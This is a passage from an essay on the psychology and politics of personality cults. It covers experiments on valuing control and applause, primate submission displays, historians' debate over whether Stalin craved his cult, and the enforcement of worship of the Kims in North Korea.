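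In their game, either a principal or an agent runs a risky project and chooses how much effort to put into it. More effort makes success more likely but costs that player more. The principal starts with the right to run the project, and she names the minimum effort the agent would have to make before she would hand it over. At exactly that minimum, keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive to her.

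The researchers then present her two options as ordinary lotteries with the same odds and payoffs, without telling her where they came from, and ask for the smallest certain sum she would accept instead of each. In an example from *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020), she would accept 140 points instead of the lottery that matches keeping control, and 160 instead of the one that matches handing it over. She had treated the two options as equal when one of them left her in charge, so being in charge must have been worth 20 points to her.

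Bartling and colleagues found that the large majority of their Swiss participants valued control beyond its practical benefits, but could not determine why. The participants may have enjoyed having power over another person, resented that person's influence over their earnings, or liked carrying out their own decisions.

Ferreira and colleagues repeated the experiment in France and Japan and changed the agent. In one version, a computer program replaced the agent, so the principal had nobody to dominate and nobody could interfere. Participants still valued control. In another, the program made decisions on behalf of a passive person whose earnings were at stake, which gave the principal power over someone again. Neither this power nor the presence of a human agent who could interfere significantly increased the value of control. Participants seemed to value carrying out their own decisions.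 In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel used a different game and concluded that most people dislike interference, but they agreed that power over others was not the main attraction.

These results are hard to reconcile with Pikulina and Tergiman's, though both could be right. Ferreira and colleagues estimated an average effect, which may be close to zero even if many people enjoy power, provided others pay to avoid it. People may also think less about power over others when they are worried about their own earnings.

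A ruler with only the tastes that Ferreira and colleagues found would refuse to delegate and might close parliament, but he would have no reason to make shopkeepers hang up his portrait.

### Paying for applause

In *Status as a Valued Resource*, Huberman, Loch and Önçüler (2004) tested whether people would give up a chance at money for public recognition, which is closer to the rewards of a cult. The American participants were 80 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania, who played in groups of four with 30 cards each. In the first round, each student handed in as many cards as he liked, and the experimenter drew one from the group's pile to pick the winner. The winner then entered a lottery for $20, in which his chance depended on how many cards he had kept. A winner who had kept 12 of his 30 cards, for example, had a 40 per cent chance of the money.

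In one version of the game, the winner of the first round went on to the lottery. In the other, the experimenter announced who had won and encouraged the rest to congratulate him. Students spent an average of 16.09 cards in the first version and 17.72 in the second. When everybody spends more, nobody's chance of winning the first round improves, but the winner has fewer cards left for the lottery. The extra spending lowered his chance of the $20 from about 46 to 41 per cent, an expected loss of just over a dollar.

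The difference is small and only just statistically significant. It came entirely from the men, whose spending rose from 16.68 to 19.70 cards, while the women's hardly changed. Different students played the two versions, so we can't tell what share of them spent more cards because of the applause. In both versions, students spent more than the roughly 13 cards that would have made sense if they cared only about the money. They may have wanted to win even without applause, or they may have misjudged the odds. The later research found that people valued status in all five national cultures it covered, and most in those with high power distance, where people more readily accept an unequal distribution of power.

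The students in this experiment applauded because the experimenter had asked them to. Even so, three of the five men who won the first round commented that the applause was nice to get, while one of the four women who won was a bit embarrassed. This is some evidence that people can enjoy praise when they know that someone else has prompted it, although nobody threatened the students who clapped.

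Nieboer (2022), in *Positional enhancement in effort-based social comparisons*, found something similar with rank. In London, 477 participants decoded letters in one-minute rounds for a flat wage of £1 each. In most versions of the experiment, they could then spend some of the wage on extra points before a chart compared their score with those of two other people. A higher score brought no money or prize, but at least half of those who could buy points did so. About half still bought points in versions where participants had already seen one another's original scores and could work out who had bought points and how many. These participants paid for a rank they had plainly not earned, whereas Xenophon's Hiero complained that honours are worthless if people do not mean them.

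Participants spent about twice as much when they had to buy points before seeing how the others had done. Nieboer found that they did so because they did not know where they stood, not because they could hide what they were doing. People unsure of their rank may therefore spend more on it than people who know it, and fear makes it especially hard for a ruler to judge his real standing.

People also seem to enjoy high status more when others don't share it. In an experiment with 226 participants, Hildreth found that people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone's status was equal. The experiment measured how people felt, so it doesn't show what they would have given up to have that status. None of these experiments offered people the chance to be bowed to, or to pay to make someone say something humiliating.

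### Submission in monkeys and apes

Other primates make displays of submission. A low-ranking rhesus macaque, for example, bares its teeth to a higher-ranking one. The primatologists Frans de Waal and Lesleigh Luttrell studied this display in a captive group in the 1980s and found that within any pair, the same monkey almost always made it. It was a more reliable guide to rank than aggression, because a low-ranking monkey sometimes threatens a superior. In some other macaque species, baring the teeth can be friendly.

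In a 2007 study of pigtailed macaques by Jessica Flack and de Waal, a monkey that bared its teeth during a conflict was usually about to withdraw. A monkey that did so in a peaceful moment seemed to be accepting a lower rank in future dealings as well. Both monkeys can gain from this because, as Huberman and colleagues point out, a hierarchy lets two animals settle who would win a fight without having one.

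Chimpanzees greet their superiors with pant-grunts, breathy grunts that often come with a bow or a crouch. De Waal's *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982) describes several struggles for the top rank that he watched in a colony at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands. Rivals stopped greeting each other while the outcome was in doubt. Afterwards, the winner might refuse to make peace until the loser had pant-grunted to him.

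A pant-grunt from a rival is useful to a dominant chimpanzee because it suggests that the rival has stopped challenging him, but he could want to hear it without knowing this. Natural selection could have made the sound satisfying, or its absence irritating, because males with that taste would have fought less and kept their rank longer. He would then want the sound for its own sake, as humans want sugar. We can't tell from his behaviour whether this is so, because he would act the same way if he understood the benefit, and we can't ask him.

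We can test whether people want deference for its own sake by removing its other benefits. In the card game, the students went home afterwards and the applause did nothing for them later, but men still gave up some of their chance of $20 for it. We would expect this if a taste for deference was once useful and now persists even when it isn't. The result does not prove that humans inherited a liking for others' submission from an ancestor they share with chimpanzees. People also learn from childhood that winners get applause, and may come to like applause for that reason.

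### Diagnosing rulers from a distance

Psychologists usually can't study dictators in a laboratory, so they work from what dictators have said and done. The best-known person to do this was Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who founded the CIA's unit for profiling foreign leaders. He studied speeches, life histories and the accounts of people who had met his subjects. In a 1986 article, Post described "mirror-hungry" leaders, who need constant admiration to ward off self-doubt. He thought they attracted followers who wanted someone to idealise.

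Post also profiled Saddam Hussein, the president of Iraq, and presented the profile to Congress in December 1990, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. He thought Saddam was rational but had the traits of malignant narcissism, which combines extreme self-regard with suspicion, aggression and little conscience. Saddam had reversed himself before when it suited him, and Post thought he might do so again if he could keep his power and reputation. Saddam stayed in Kuwait until a coalition led by the United States drove him out. Post could reply that nobody had offered Saddam an acceptable way out, which shows how hard it is to test a profile even when it makes a prediction.

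In *Why Tyrants Go Too Far* (2002), the political scientist Betty Glad applied the diagnosis of malignant narcissism to Hitler, Stalin and Saddam Hussein. She argued that the condition can help a man rise, because he is ruthless and sure of himself, but becomes self-defeating once he has absolute power. With nobody left to restrain him, he can act on his fantasies. He then overreaches, makes more enemies and becomes more suspicious.

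Post and Glad both drew on a few notorious cases. In *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen* (2020), Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros instead used scholars' ratings of candidates in elections around the world to compare autocrats with other politicians. The scholars rated the autocrats as less agreeable and more narcissistic, psychopathic and manipulative than the other candidates.

All three studies have a problem with hindsight bias. An expert who knows that a president has covered the capital with his own portrait will probably rate him as a narcissist. Explaining the portraits by his narcissism would then be circular. To avoid this, raters would have to judge him on evidence from before he had a cult, preferably without knowing who he was.

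The choice of subjects also limits these studies. Post and Glad chose men who were already famous for their brutality, so we can't tell from their cases how common narcissism is among tyrants in general, or how many narcissists never become tyrants. Nai and Toros had a comparison group, but they could include only people who ran against rival candidates in elections, which excludes Stalin and the Kims.

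Finally, holding office may change people. A man who hears for 20 years that he is a genius may come to believe it, and will probably take criticism badly. If he seems narcissistic by then, the cult may have caused it. Glad's argument implies that power brought out the worst in the leaders she studied. To separate cause from effect, researchers would need to compare the same leaders before and after they took power, but most dictators were too obscure beforehand for anyone to have studied them.

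Even an accurate diagnosis of narcissism would not settle whether the ruler wanted esteem, as Post's mirror-hungry leader does, or submission.

### From a dollar to a country

A student who gives up $1.08 to set a stranger's earnings is very different from a ruler who reorganises a country around his own praise. Part of the difference may be what each has to pay. When setting the stranger's earnings was free, about 81 per cent of Pikulina and Tergiman's students chose to do it, though many of them wanted to be generous. A ruler's treasury pays for his statues, and his subjects do the chanting. He may therefore need only a mild taste for praise to demand a great deal of it, so the size of a cult is a poor guide to how strongly he craves praise.

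Rulers also probably love power more than most people do. Suppose 28 per cent of people enjoy power for its own sake and are twice as likely as others to seek and win each of three promotions. They would then make up about three-quarters of those who reached the top. Only the 28 per cent is a real figure, and the calculation does not apply to rulers who inherited their positions, as Kim Jong-un and Bashar al-Assad did. But it illustrates how a taste that is fairly common among students could be much more common among rulers.

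The experiments make it reasonable to think that ordinary people can want power or rank for its own sake, so the craving explanation does not require every ruler with a cult to be mentally ill. They provide much less evidence about a desire for submission. The students who paid for power mostly exercised it in secret, and those who paid for status got applause or a taller bar on a chart. A person could enjoy these things and still be embarrassed to see a crowd bow to him.

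The stakes were also too low to show how strong these desires are. No student had to choose between applause and safety, as a ruler may have to when flatterers hide bad news from him.

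## Did Stalin want his cult?

Stalin left more evidence about his motives than most rulers do. He corrected drafts by hand, so historians can compare what his subordinates wrote about him with what he allowed them to print. Since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, they have also been able to read much of his correspondence. They still disagree about whether he craved the cult, put up with it or found it useful.

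### Khrushchev's charge

Three years after Stalin's death, Khrushchev (1956) told a Communist Party congress that the cult had grown so large chiefly because Stalin himself had promoted it. His best evidence was the *Short Biography*, an official life of Stalin published in a new edition after the war. According to Khrushchev, Stalin approved all the flattery in the draft, marked where he thought the praise was insufficient, and added more by hand.

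In one addition, Stalin called himself "the guiding force of the Party and the state". In others, he wrote that his genius had allowed him to guess the enemy's plans and defeat them. He also added that he had never let his work be marred by "the slightest hint of vanity, conceit or self-adulation".

Two of Khrushchev's other examples are weaker. The draft called Stalin "the Lenin of today", which Khrushchev said Stalin found inadequate. Stalin's version called him the worthy continuer of Lenin's work or, "as it is said in our Party", the Lenin of today. That is arguably more modest, because it presents him first as Lenin's successor and attributes the bolder comparison to others. The draft also said that a commission directed by Stalin had prepared the *Short Course*, the party's official history, published in 1938. The final version said that Stalin wrote it. Khrushchev treated this as simply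 stealing credit, but the archives have since shown that Stalin rewrote much of the book.

Khrushchev was not a neutral witness. He had enjoyed a regional cult of his own, including a "Song of Khrushchev", as Pisch records. Blaming Stalin's cult on Stalin's vanity could also make the men who had helped to run it feel less responsible. Khrushchev wrongly told the congress that Stalin had last visited a village in January 1928. Baberowski (2015), in *Gesichter eines Despoten* ("Faces of a Despot"), reproduces a photograph of Stalin at a collective farm near Sochi in 1933. The additions to the biography are harder to dismiss, because Khrushchev quoted them word for word from a draft.

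The American political scientist Robert Tucker turned the charge into a psychological theory in *Stalin as Revolutionary* (1973) and *Stalin in Power* (1990). He drew on the psychoanalyst Karen Horney, who thought that an anxious child may take refuge in an imaginary, perfect version of himself and, as an adult, need other people to confirm it. In Tucker's account, Stalin's perfect self was a revolutionary hero and a second Lenin. Praise supported this image, while old comrades threatened it because they remembered how minor a figure he had been in 1917. Tucker accepted that the cult had political uses, but he thought they could not explain why it kept growing once Stalin's power was almost absolute.

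The theory can explain the sentence about vanity, since a perfect Bolshevik would be modest and Stalin would want praise for that too. But it is hard to test because it fits either response to a compliment. If Stalin accepts one, he needs admiration, and if he refuses, he is living up to his ideal of modesty. Davies and Harris, in *Joseph Stalin*, call the psychological history behind Tucker's first volume "always rather speculative". They consider the second more rounded because it gives weight to Russia's authoritarian traditions as well as to Stalin's personality.

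### What he cut, kept and added in 1938

In February 1938 Stalin tried to stop a book in his honour, the collection *Stories of the Childhood of Stalin*, and suggested burning it. In his *Letter on Publications for Children* (1938), sent to the leaders of the Communist youth league, he wrote that the book was full of factual errors and undeserved praise, and that flatterers had led the author astray. Worse, he wrote, it would teach children to believe in infallible heroes. He said the Bolsheviks held that the people make heroes, and he attributed the opposite view to their old rivals, the Socialist Revolutionaries.

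The Stalin whom Khrushchev described seems unlikely to have written this, but Stalin may have had a reason besides modesty. Davies and Harris report that the sources on his early life in Georgia were especially subject to manipulation and censorship. Old acquaintances could contradict invented stories about his childhood, and Stalin may have disliked losing control of the subject more than he disliked the praise.

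The *Short Course* is a better test, because Stalin had to decide line by line how much praise to keep. It was compulsory reading for Soviet citizens, and more than 40 million copies circulated. In *Cult of Personality*, James von Geldern gives the traditional view that historians rewrote the party's past at Stalin's direction to make him a central figure. David Brandenberger (2020) gives a different account in *Stalin as historian*. He and the Russian researcher Mikhail Zelenov spent 12 years on a study of the *Short Course*, comparing the published text with the draft Stalin received in April 1938.

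Two party historians, Yemelian Yaroslavsky and Petr Pospelov, had written that draft. *The Short Course on Party History*, by Brandenberger and Zelenov, recounts that a third, V. G. Knorin, was supposed to work with them, but the authorities arrested him in June 1937. After that, his colleagues had good reason to worry about praising Stalin too little. They credited Stalin with almost everything important the party had done since Lenin's death in 1924.

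Stalin spent the summer rewriting the book. He cut paragraphs and whole pages about himself. Elsewhere he kept an achievement but credited it to Lenin or the party's central leadership. In August, Pospelov wrote to him to protest that he had removed too much. Stalin also cut much of the material on ordinary workers, national minorities and foreign communists, and he toned down the draft's account of a vast conspiracy, which it blamed for most of the party's troubles. He added more theory and built the story around the party's success in creating socialism in one country. He left in some praise of himself, and the published book was still part of his cult.

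Stalin would probably have cut some of the material about himself anyway, because he was shortening the whole book and disliked flowery prose. But giving his own achievements to Lenin saved no space, so he must have had another reason for that. His edits mainly benefited the party leadership, though, and every reader knew that he headed it.

Brandenberger concludes that Stalin regarded his cult as a necessary evil. Many Soviet citizens had too little education to follow Marxist theory, so the party gave them a man to represent it. He makes a similar case in *Stalin as symbol* (2009), a study of the official biography. It concludes that the cult was "much more of a populist effort" than an exercise in self-aggrandisement, in a passage reprinted in Perlego's collection of book extracts, *Stalin's Cult of Personality*. More orthodox propaganda had frustrated the party in the 1920s. Pisch quotes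 a remark that fits this explanation, in which Stalin reportedly said that the people needed a tsar, "someone to revere and in whose name to live and labour".

This is still the control explanation, but Stalin's cult, unlike Assad's, was supposed to persuade people. Even so, Brandenberger calls Stalin "a shameless narcissist" who may well have liked much of what people said about him.

The British historian Sarah Davies reaches a similar view from other documents. In its review of two essay collections, the online historians' forum H-Soz-Kult summarises her view of Stalin as a Marxist more concerned with toning the cult down than with manufacturing it. According to another Perlego extract, from *Stalin's World*, he rarely discussed his cult in public. When speaking to select audiences, he criticised personality cults within the party but excused the worship of rulers as a result of the population's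 backwardness. He told the German writer Emil Ludwig in 1931 that outstanding individuals matter only if they understand the conditions they live in and how to change them.

Stalin also complained about the small cults forming around regional party leaders. Those complaints are poor evidence of modesty, since a ruler who craved praise or feared rivals would also object to others being praised.

### Was the modesty staged?

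The historian Jan Plamper thinks Stalin wanted the cult and deliberately disowned it. He calls this "immodest modesty", according to New Books Network's *Jan Plamper, "The Stalin Cult"*. A party that believed in collective leadership could hardly admire a self-promoter, so the praise had to look as if it came from below. Stalin's reluctance then became another thing to praise. A magazine for leaders of the Young Pioneers, the Soviet children's organisation, began its list of his character traits with "Modesty and simplicity", according to a passage by Pisch that Perlego reprints.

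In *The Stalin Cult* (2012), Plamper explains that the same embarrassment kept the party from setting up a ministry to run the cult. Newspapers, artists' unions, publishers and individual patrons each produced part of it, and Stalin could overrule any of them. His secretaries vetted photographs, and he looked at some himself. He refused to pose for portraits, according to Times Higher Education's *The Stalin Cult*, but he did not neglect his image. When German newspapers reported in 1932 that he was ill, he let the American photographer James Abbe take his picture for the *New York Times*. Baberowski points out that nobody in the West would have believed a denial from Moscow.

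Most historians accept that Stalin's public modesty was part of the cult, as Behrends (2015) confirms in *Jan Plamper*, a review of Plamper's book. Staging less clearly explains what he did in private in 1938, because a show of modesty needs an audience. The letter about the childhood stories appeared in a Soviet history journal only in 1953, after his death. Youth-league officials must have talked about it, but the public could not admire him for it. Stalin also deleted pages from the *Short Course*, but its millions of readers never saw those pages and so could not admire his restraint.

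Even so, Stalin's private restraint does not prove that he disliked praise. He may have enjoyed compliments but disliked clumsy ones, and removing the silliest flattery would have made the rest more convincing.

The letter also makes it harder to believe that the cult grew against his will. If he could propose burning one book, he could have stopped other tributes, so he must have accepted those he knew about and left alone. He did not know about everything. Davies and Harris cite a finding that the Politburo, the party's highest committee, took 89 per cent of its decisions without him while he was on holiday in the mid-1930s. But he can hardly have overlooked the national anthem, which said he had brought the people up. Khrushchev told the congress that Stalin had chosen the text himself.

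### From his fiftieth birthday to his seventieth

The cult began in earnest in December 1929, when Stalin celebrated his fiftieth birthday. He had just defeated Nikolai Bukharin, his last serious rival, and nobody openly contested his leadership, but he still had reasons to want more support. Khrushchev guessed that 99 per cent of the delegates in front of him had known little or nothing about Stalin before 1924. Many officials had backed Stalin because they thought he served their interests, and they became less sure of this when he set them impossible production targets. A campaign to make him famous and hard to criticise would have been useful.

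By the mid-1930s *Pravda*, the party newspaper, was presenting Stalin as the supreme leader of party and state. Pisch finds that the emphasis in posters also moved from heroic workers to Stalin by about 1935. In 1934 publishers issued more than 240 political posters, averaging about 30,000 copies each. In 1937 they issued only 70, but printed hundreds of thousands of copies of some.

Stalin appeared more secure by then than in 1929, so the growth of the cult seems to support Tucker. However, Davies and Harris write that he never felt entirely safe. He feared war and foreign infiltration, and they argue that the Great Terror of 1936 to 1938, in which he had many of his own officials killed, makes sense only as a response to that insecurity. He may therefore still have wanted the cult for protection.

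The clearest change came after Germany invaded in June 1941, when Stalin faced the worst danger of his career and his picture appeared less often. Behrends reports fewer images of him on *Pravda*'s front page from 1941 to 1943, and Pisch finds fewer posters of him in 1941 and 1942. Images of him became more common again once victory looked likely. This doesn't fit well with any theory in which a ruler demands more praise whenever he feels threatened, whether for protection or reassurance. It makes sense if somebody was managing his reputation, since readers who see a leader's portrait beside news of a defeat may blame him for it. A vain ruler might also have wanted to avoid that blame, but he would have had to go without a good deal of praise for two years.

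The cult reached its height after the war. By the late 1940s, Behrends writes, a painter could bring Stalin to mind without showing him. Stalin's seventieth birthday in 1949 was an enormous public celebration. Meanwhile, Baberowski writes, Stalin withdrew from view. He spent months at a time at his houses in the Caucasus, and nobody thought of disobeying him.

### Who supplied the praise?

The H-Soz-Kult review reports a near-consensus that the people around Stalin were the main force behind the cult. The historian Benno Ennker argues that Stalin's lieutenants promoted it in their dangerous competition for influence over him. The best-known example is Lazar Kaganovich, who coined the word "Stalinism". An ideology named after Stalin would have put him level with Marx and Lenin, but another of Perlego's extracts notes that the word never entered regular Soviet vocabulary in Stalin's lifetime.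 If Stalin craved praise, he passed up one of the greatest compliments a Marxist could receive. He may have calculated that being Lenin's heir was worth more than having an ideology named after him.

Stalin's lieutenants gained as well. Kaganovich, who was responsible for building the Moscow Metro, had a following as "Iron Lazar". Kliment Voroshilov, the defence commissar, gave loyal artists his patronage and arranged access to scarce resources and to Stalin. Aleksandr Gerasimov's 1938 painting of Stalin and Voroshilov in the Kremlin is one of the most famous pictures of the period. By promoting Stalin's cult, these men could secure prominent places near him.

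The same thing happened in the provinces, where local bosses had cults of their own. The historian Malte Rolf studied these "little Stalins" and explains their cults by the interests of competing bureaucracies. Renaming places was part of this culture. Tsaritsyn became Stalingrad in 1925, well before the birthday campaign, and Tver took the name of Mikhail Kalinin, the nominal head of state, in 1931. Towns, streets, factories and schools also took the names of regional party leaders and even of the directors of large enterprises. The patron could gain a visible sign of his standing, and a factory director could hope that his plant's powerful namesake would keep it supplied with coal. If the patron fell from power, though, the name could become an embarrassment. Stalin's name carried less risk, and local officials had reasons to ask for it whether or not he wanted them to.

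Pisch explains that after the war the state paid artists more for large canvases than for small ones, for full-length portraits than for head-and-shoulders ones, and for a man in uniform than for the same man in a suit. Painters who needed money therefore had reason to paint Stalin life-size or bigger, standing, and in uniform. A first-class Stalin Prize brought another 100,000 roubles. Some intellectuals needed no payment. The review cites Irina Paperno's work on writers who longed for Stalin to dominate them.

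People were also flattering Bolshevik leaders before Stalin had much power. Pisch retells a story about one of them, Grigorii Zinoviev, from the memoirs of the revolutionary Victor Serge. Two admirers brought Zinoviev a sumptuous cover for one of his pamphlets, showing him in profile like a Roman governor. He thanked them warmly, but after they left he told Serge that it was in terrible taste and asked him to print very few copies and have a simpler cover made.

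Competition among subordinates can thus explain much of the cult's size and, through flattery inflation, some of its extravagance, but not the additions Stalin wrote into his biography by hand.

Mao also had eager flatterers, but he was more open than Stalin about what he gained from them. In 1965 he told the American journalist Edgar Snow that Khrushchev had probably fallen from power because he had no cult of personality at all. Mao had lost influence over daily government after the famine of 1959 to 1961, and his cult let him bypass his colleagues and appeal directly to young people. He distrusted Lin Biao and his other flatterers, who used the cult against their own rivals, but he kept using it himself, so he seems to have wanted it for control. He also faced opposition within the leadership in the mid-1960s, whereas by 1949 Stalin had not faced an open challenger for 20 years.

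### Stalin on the six tests

1. Did the demand outlast the threat? Stalin kept making fresh efforts when he seemed to have nothing left to fear. He added to his biography after the war, and in July 1951 he signed a resolution for a monument to himself on the Volga–Don Canal. Two months later he released 33 tons of copper for it. This is the best evidence for a craving, but it has two weaknesses. Khrushchev, who said that nobody could even have imagined a plot in the party after the war, also described Stalin's suspicions growing to unbelievable dimensions. And the passages on military genius had a political use. Marshal Georgy Zhukov had come out of the war as a national hero, and Stalin removed him from command of the ground forces in 1946. Claiming the credit for victory made it harder for any general to rival him. No such explanation fits the monument well.

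2. Did he want praise in private? According to Khrushchev, Stalin loved watching *The Unforgettable Year 1919*, a film in which he stood on the steps of an armoured train and fought off the enemy with a sabre. It is hard to see what political use he could have made of his own enjoyment. Deference was plentiful in private too. The letters his colleagues sent him were friendly and informal in the early 1930s, and sycophantic a decade later. Baberowski's photographs from Sochi in 1933 show Lavrenty Beria, then a regional party chief, chopping wood and making fires for him like a servant. Guests at the house described malicious games of power. Khrushchev, who once had to spend a month of his holiday with Stalin, remembered it as sheer torture.

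These scenes suggest a taste for submission more than for esteem, but they also gave Stalin a chance to watch his guests closely. His adopted son, however, recalled that when Stalin's son Vasily used the family name to escape punishment, Stalin shouted at him, "You're not Stalin and I'm not Stalin," and said that the real Stalin was Soviet power, the figure in the newspapers and portraits. Plamper retells this story to show that citizens knew the figure and not the man. If Stalin meant it, he may not have taken praise of that figure very personally. Baberowski believes that Stalin came to see himself as the propaganda showed him, so his attitude to the cult may have changed with age.

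3. Did it have to be sincere? The party wanted people to believe in Stalin, and those who ran the cult tried to learn how it was going down, for example by putting out comment books at exhibitions. It succeeded with some of them. After Khrushchev's speech, people across the country wrote angry or distressed letters in Stalin's defence. But a leader who wanted to mobilise the country needed believers whether or not he enjoyed having them. Stalin seems to have made little effort to find out for himself whether people loved him. When he turned up unannounced at the farm near Sochi, Baberowski sees no joy in the peasants' posture, only tension. The evidence fits control by persuasion, and it does not tell us whether Stalin had a craving as well.

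4. Was he the audience? Mostly he was not. He never drove through cheering crowds in an open car, and most citizens saw him at a distance or in a newsreel, if they saw him at all. In 1940 he called on an old friend in Moscow, and the woman who opened the door fell backwards in shock. She explained that she had thought his portrait was coming towards her. Even his birthday presents were for other people to look at. In 1949 they filled the Pushkin Museum in Moscow, which displayed them until 1953. Some gifts to Soviet leaders came from factory collectives, and Arab News describes a later Moscow exhibition that included such pieces. A public display told visitors that everyone else had sent something, and it gave factories a reason to outdo one another. The monument on the canal is an oddity. Khrushchev complained that hardly anyone went there, so it was badly placed to impress either the public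 or Stalin.

5. Did he pay for it at a net loss? The country did. People near the canal had been living in huts since the war while the state spent huge sums on the monument. Khrushchev also blamed flattering films for Stalin's ignorance of farming. They showed collective farmers at tables loaded with geese and turkeys, and Stalin proposed to raise farm taxes by 40 billion roubles, on the grounds that each farmer need only sell one more chicken. In 1952 the farms had earned about 26 billion roubles from everything they sold to the state. His colleagues told him the truth, Khrushchev said, and he did not listen. But a craving for praise is not the only reason a dictator might ignore bad news, and none of this endangered his hold on power. When publicity could have hurt him, in 1941, there was less of it. That fits a man who treated the cult as a tool.

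6. Did he lose interest once he had better information about loyalty? Stalin had a secret police force that reported to him, and the flattery continued. His treatment of Voroshilov suggests that he did not place much trust in flattery anyway. Few men had done more to fill the country with portraits of Stalin. Yet according to Khrushchev, Stalin came to suspect him of being an English agent, barred him from Politburo meetings unless he telephoned for permission, and had a listening device installed in his home. Screening therefore explains little about Stalin's later years. The praise may have continued because it kept his colleagues divided, because he enjoyed it, or because none of them dared to stop first.

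## Whom does enforced worship serve in North Korea?

The Soviet leadership turned against Stalin's cult within three years of his death. In North Korea, Kim Il-sung died in 1994 and his son Kim Jong-il in 2011, but the state, now led by Kim Il-sung's grandson Kim Jong-un, still makes people bow to portraits of both. Neither man can still enjoy this worship, so someone else must have a reason to keep it going.

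### The Ten Principles

On 14 April 1974, the day before Kim Il-sung's 62nd birthday, the ruling party publicised the Ten Principles for the Establishment of the One-Ideology System. According to Daily NK, a news site with sources inside the country, the principles outrank the constitution in practice. The third makes Kim Il-sung's authority absolute, the fourth turns his ideology into a faith and his instructions into a creed, and the fifth demands unconditional obedience. *A Study on the Ten Principles of the Monolithic Guidance System of North Korea* (Song, 2019) compares the principles to the Ten Commandments.

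The principles have 65 clauses. The UN Human Rights Council published translations of several in 2014, in the findings of its commission of inquiry into North Korea. One requires people to worship Kim Il-sung's statues, plaster casts and badges. Another requires them to attend more than two hours of study sessions without absence and to make a habit of it.

Kim Jong-il drafted the principles with help from the party ideologist Hwang Jang-yop, soon after becoming his father's designated successor. Clause 10.1 called for the "one and only leadership of the Central Party", and people understood "Central Party" to mean Kim Jong-il. The principles therefore required everyone to obey him as well as worship his father.

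Kim Jong-un used the same device in 2013, when his government revised the principles for the first time in 39 years. NK Econ Watch's *DPRK updates "Ten Principles"* (2013) collects reports that the new version added Kim Jong-il's name, dropped all reference to communism and mentioned nuclear arms in the prologue. In a copy smuggled out of the country, the third article demands absolute authority for the two dead leaders "and the Party". Ishimaru (2014), in *Program for the Legitimization of Kim Jong-un Regime*, explains that "the Party" means Kim Jong-un. According to a news report reposted as *The North Korea's Workers Party revised its 10 founding principles* (2013), the new version also says that the "Baekdu bloodline", the official name for the Kim family, must carry on the revolution "eternally".

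### One week under the rules

The UN commission could not enter North Korea. Instead, it heard about 80 witnesses in public and interviewed more than 240 people in confidence, according to a United Nations press release. Their accounts and those in Byman and Lind's *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (2010) allow a composite sketch of a factory worker's week, though practice varies by place and year.

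Each morning a North Korean citizen pins on a badge with a leader's face, and everyone he passes can see whether he has remembered it. A loudspeaker fixed in his home broadcasts official news, including the names and addresses of criminals, and inspectors visit to check that it still works.

He also goes to political study, where he has to memorise dates and long speeches by Kim Il-sung and answer questions about them. A neighbourhood chief appointed by the party keeps track of who attends and how well they do, and she knows by the end of the day if he has stayed away.

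He cleans the portraits once a week. When the commission reported, every household had to display at least three pictures, one of Kim Il-sung, one of Kim Jong-il and one of the two men talking. He could hardly neglect this duty unnoticed. He belongs to a neighbourhood watch of 20 to 40 households, whose leader may visit at any time, even at night, to look for unregistered guests.

Keeping quiet is harder in the weekly criticism session, where each participant must stand up, recite from the Ten Principles, describe how he fell short of them, and name a failing in at least one other member of the group. Schoolchildren may not sit down until they have done so, and the sessions continue throughout adult life, even in prison camps. A participant could agree with a friend beforehand that each will accuse the other of being late for work, but the friend could then report him for rigging the session.

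Such reports are a constant danger because the security agencies run a large network of secret informers. Byman and Lind quote Kongdan Oh and Ralph Hassig, who observe that two people who trust each other may discuss sensitive matters, but when a third joins them "nothing can be said". The worker may despise the Kims and suspect that his neighbours do too, but after a week like this they have all heard one another praise the Kims.

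### What happens to people who slip

Honest mistakes can bring severe punishment. One witness told the commission that his father had mopped up a spilt drink with a newspaper without noticing Kim Jong-il's picture on it. The authorities sent the father to a political prison camp and reclassified the family as hostile, which meant decades of official discrimination. Security agents investigated a hospital employee for a month for breaking the glass on a portrait of Kim Il-sung while cleaning it. A journalist, Jang Hae-sung, spent six months in a training camp for misspelling Kim Il-sung's name.

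Punishing people for damaging the leader's portrait is a poor test of loyalty, since devoted people drop picture frames as often as anyone else. It teaches people to handle his image with more care than almost anything else they own, and it gives anyone with a grudge an easy accusation.

High rank does not protect North Korean officials. In December 2013 the regime executed Jang Song-thaek, Kim Jong-un's uncle and reputedly the second most powerful man in the country. The published charges included "half-heartedly clapping" when the party announced Kim's election to a military post. The regime almost certainly killed Jang because he was powerful, but everyone who read the charge learned that officials watch how people clap.

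### Control, devotion or both?

Byman and Lind argue that the Kims stay in power with the same methods as other dictators. To prevent a revolution, they restrict independent groups, control ideas and information, and use force. To prevent a coup, they buy off the elite, extract aid from foreign governments, and set up institutions that make plotting difficult. They most need to please a small group of about 200 to 5,000 people, depending on who is counted.

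The cult belongs among the ideas, and Byman and Lind give it two uses. It creates charisma for a leader who lacks it, and it weakens members of the elite who might become rivals. In 1961, East German diplomats had noticed how it could do this. They reported that the museum of the Korean War was built entirely around Kim Il-sung, with at least 12 figures of him and a single panel on the Soviet role in liberating Korea. A general can't easily become a national hero if Kim gets the credit for every victory.

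Other scholars put more weight on devotion. B. R. Myers argues in *The Cleanest Race* (2010) that official propaganda presents Koreans as childlike innocents whom a "Parent Leader" protects from a hostile world, and that many North Koreans accept this picture. Charles Armstrong describes the Kims as the nation's symbolic family, and Bruce Cumings stresses how well this fits Confucian ideas about loyalty and respect for parents. In *North Korea: Beyond Charismatic Politics* (2012), Heonik Kwon and Byung-Ho Chung call the country a "theatre state", a term from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. They argue that the state's spectacles helped turn one man's charisma into something his family could inherit.

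Some of the commission's witnesses had plainly been believers, unlike the Syrians who only acted as if they revered Assad. One said that as a schoolboy he never thought of drawing anything but pictures that would please Kim Il-sung, and that he hoped to die fighting for the Kims.

Byman and Lind can accept all this, because in their account ideology is meant to persuade people, and believers obey without being watched. But the regime has never relied on belief alone. In June 2001 a young worker in the city of Nampo hung up a few dozen hand-printed posters calling for Kim Jong-il's overthrow. Over five months, investigators took writing samples from every inhabitant over the age of ten. They caught him after he confided in a friend who was an informer, and hanged him in front of his family and the city's population.

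### Asking the people who left

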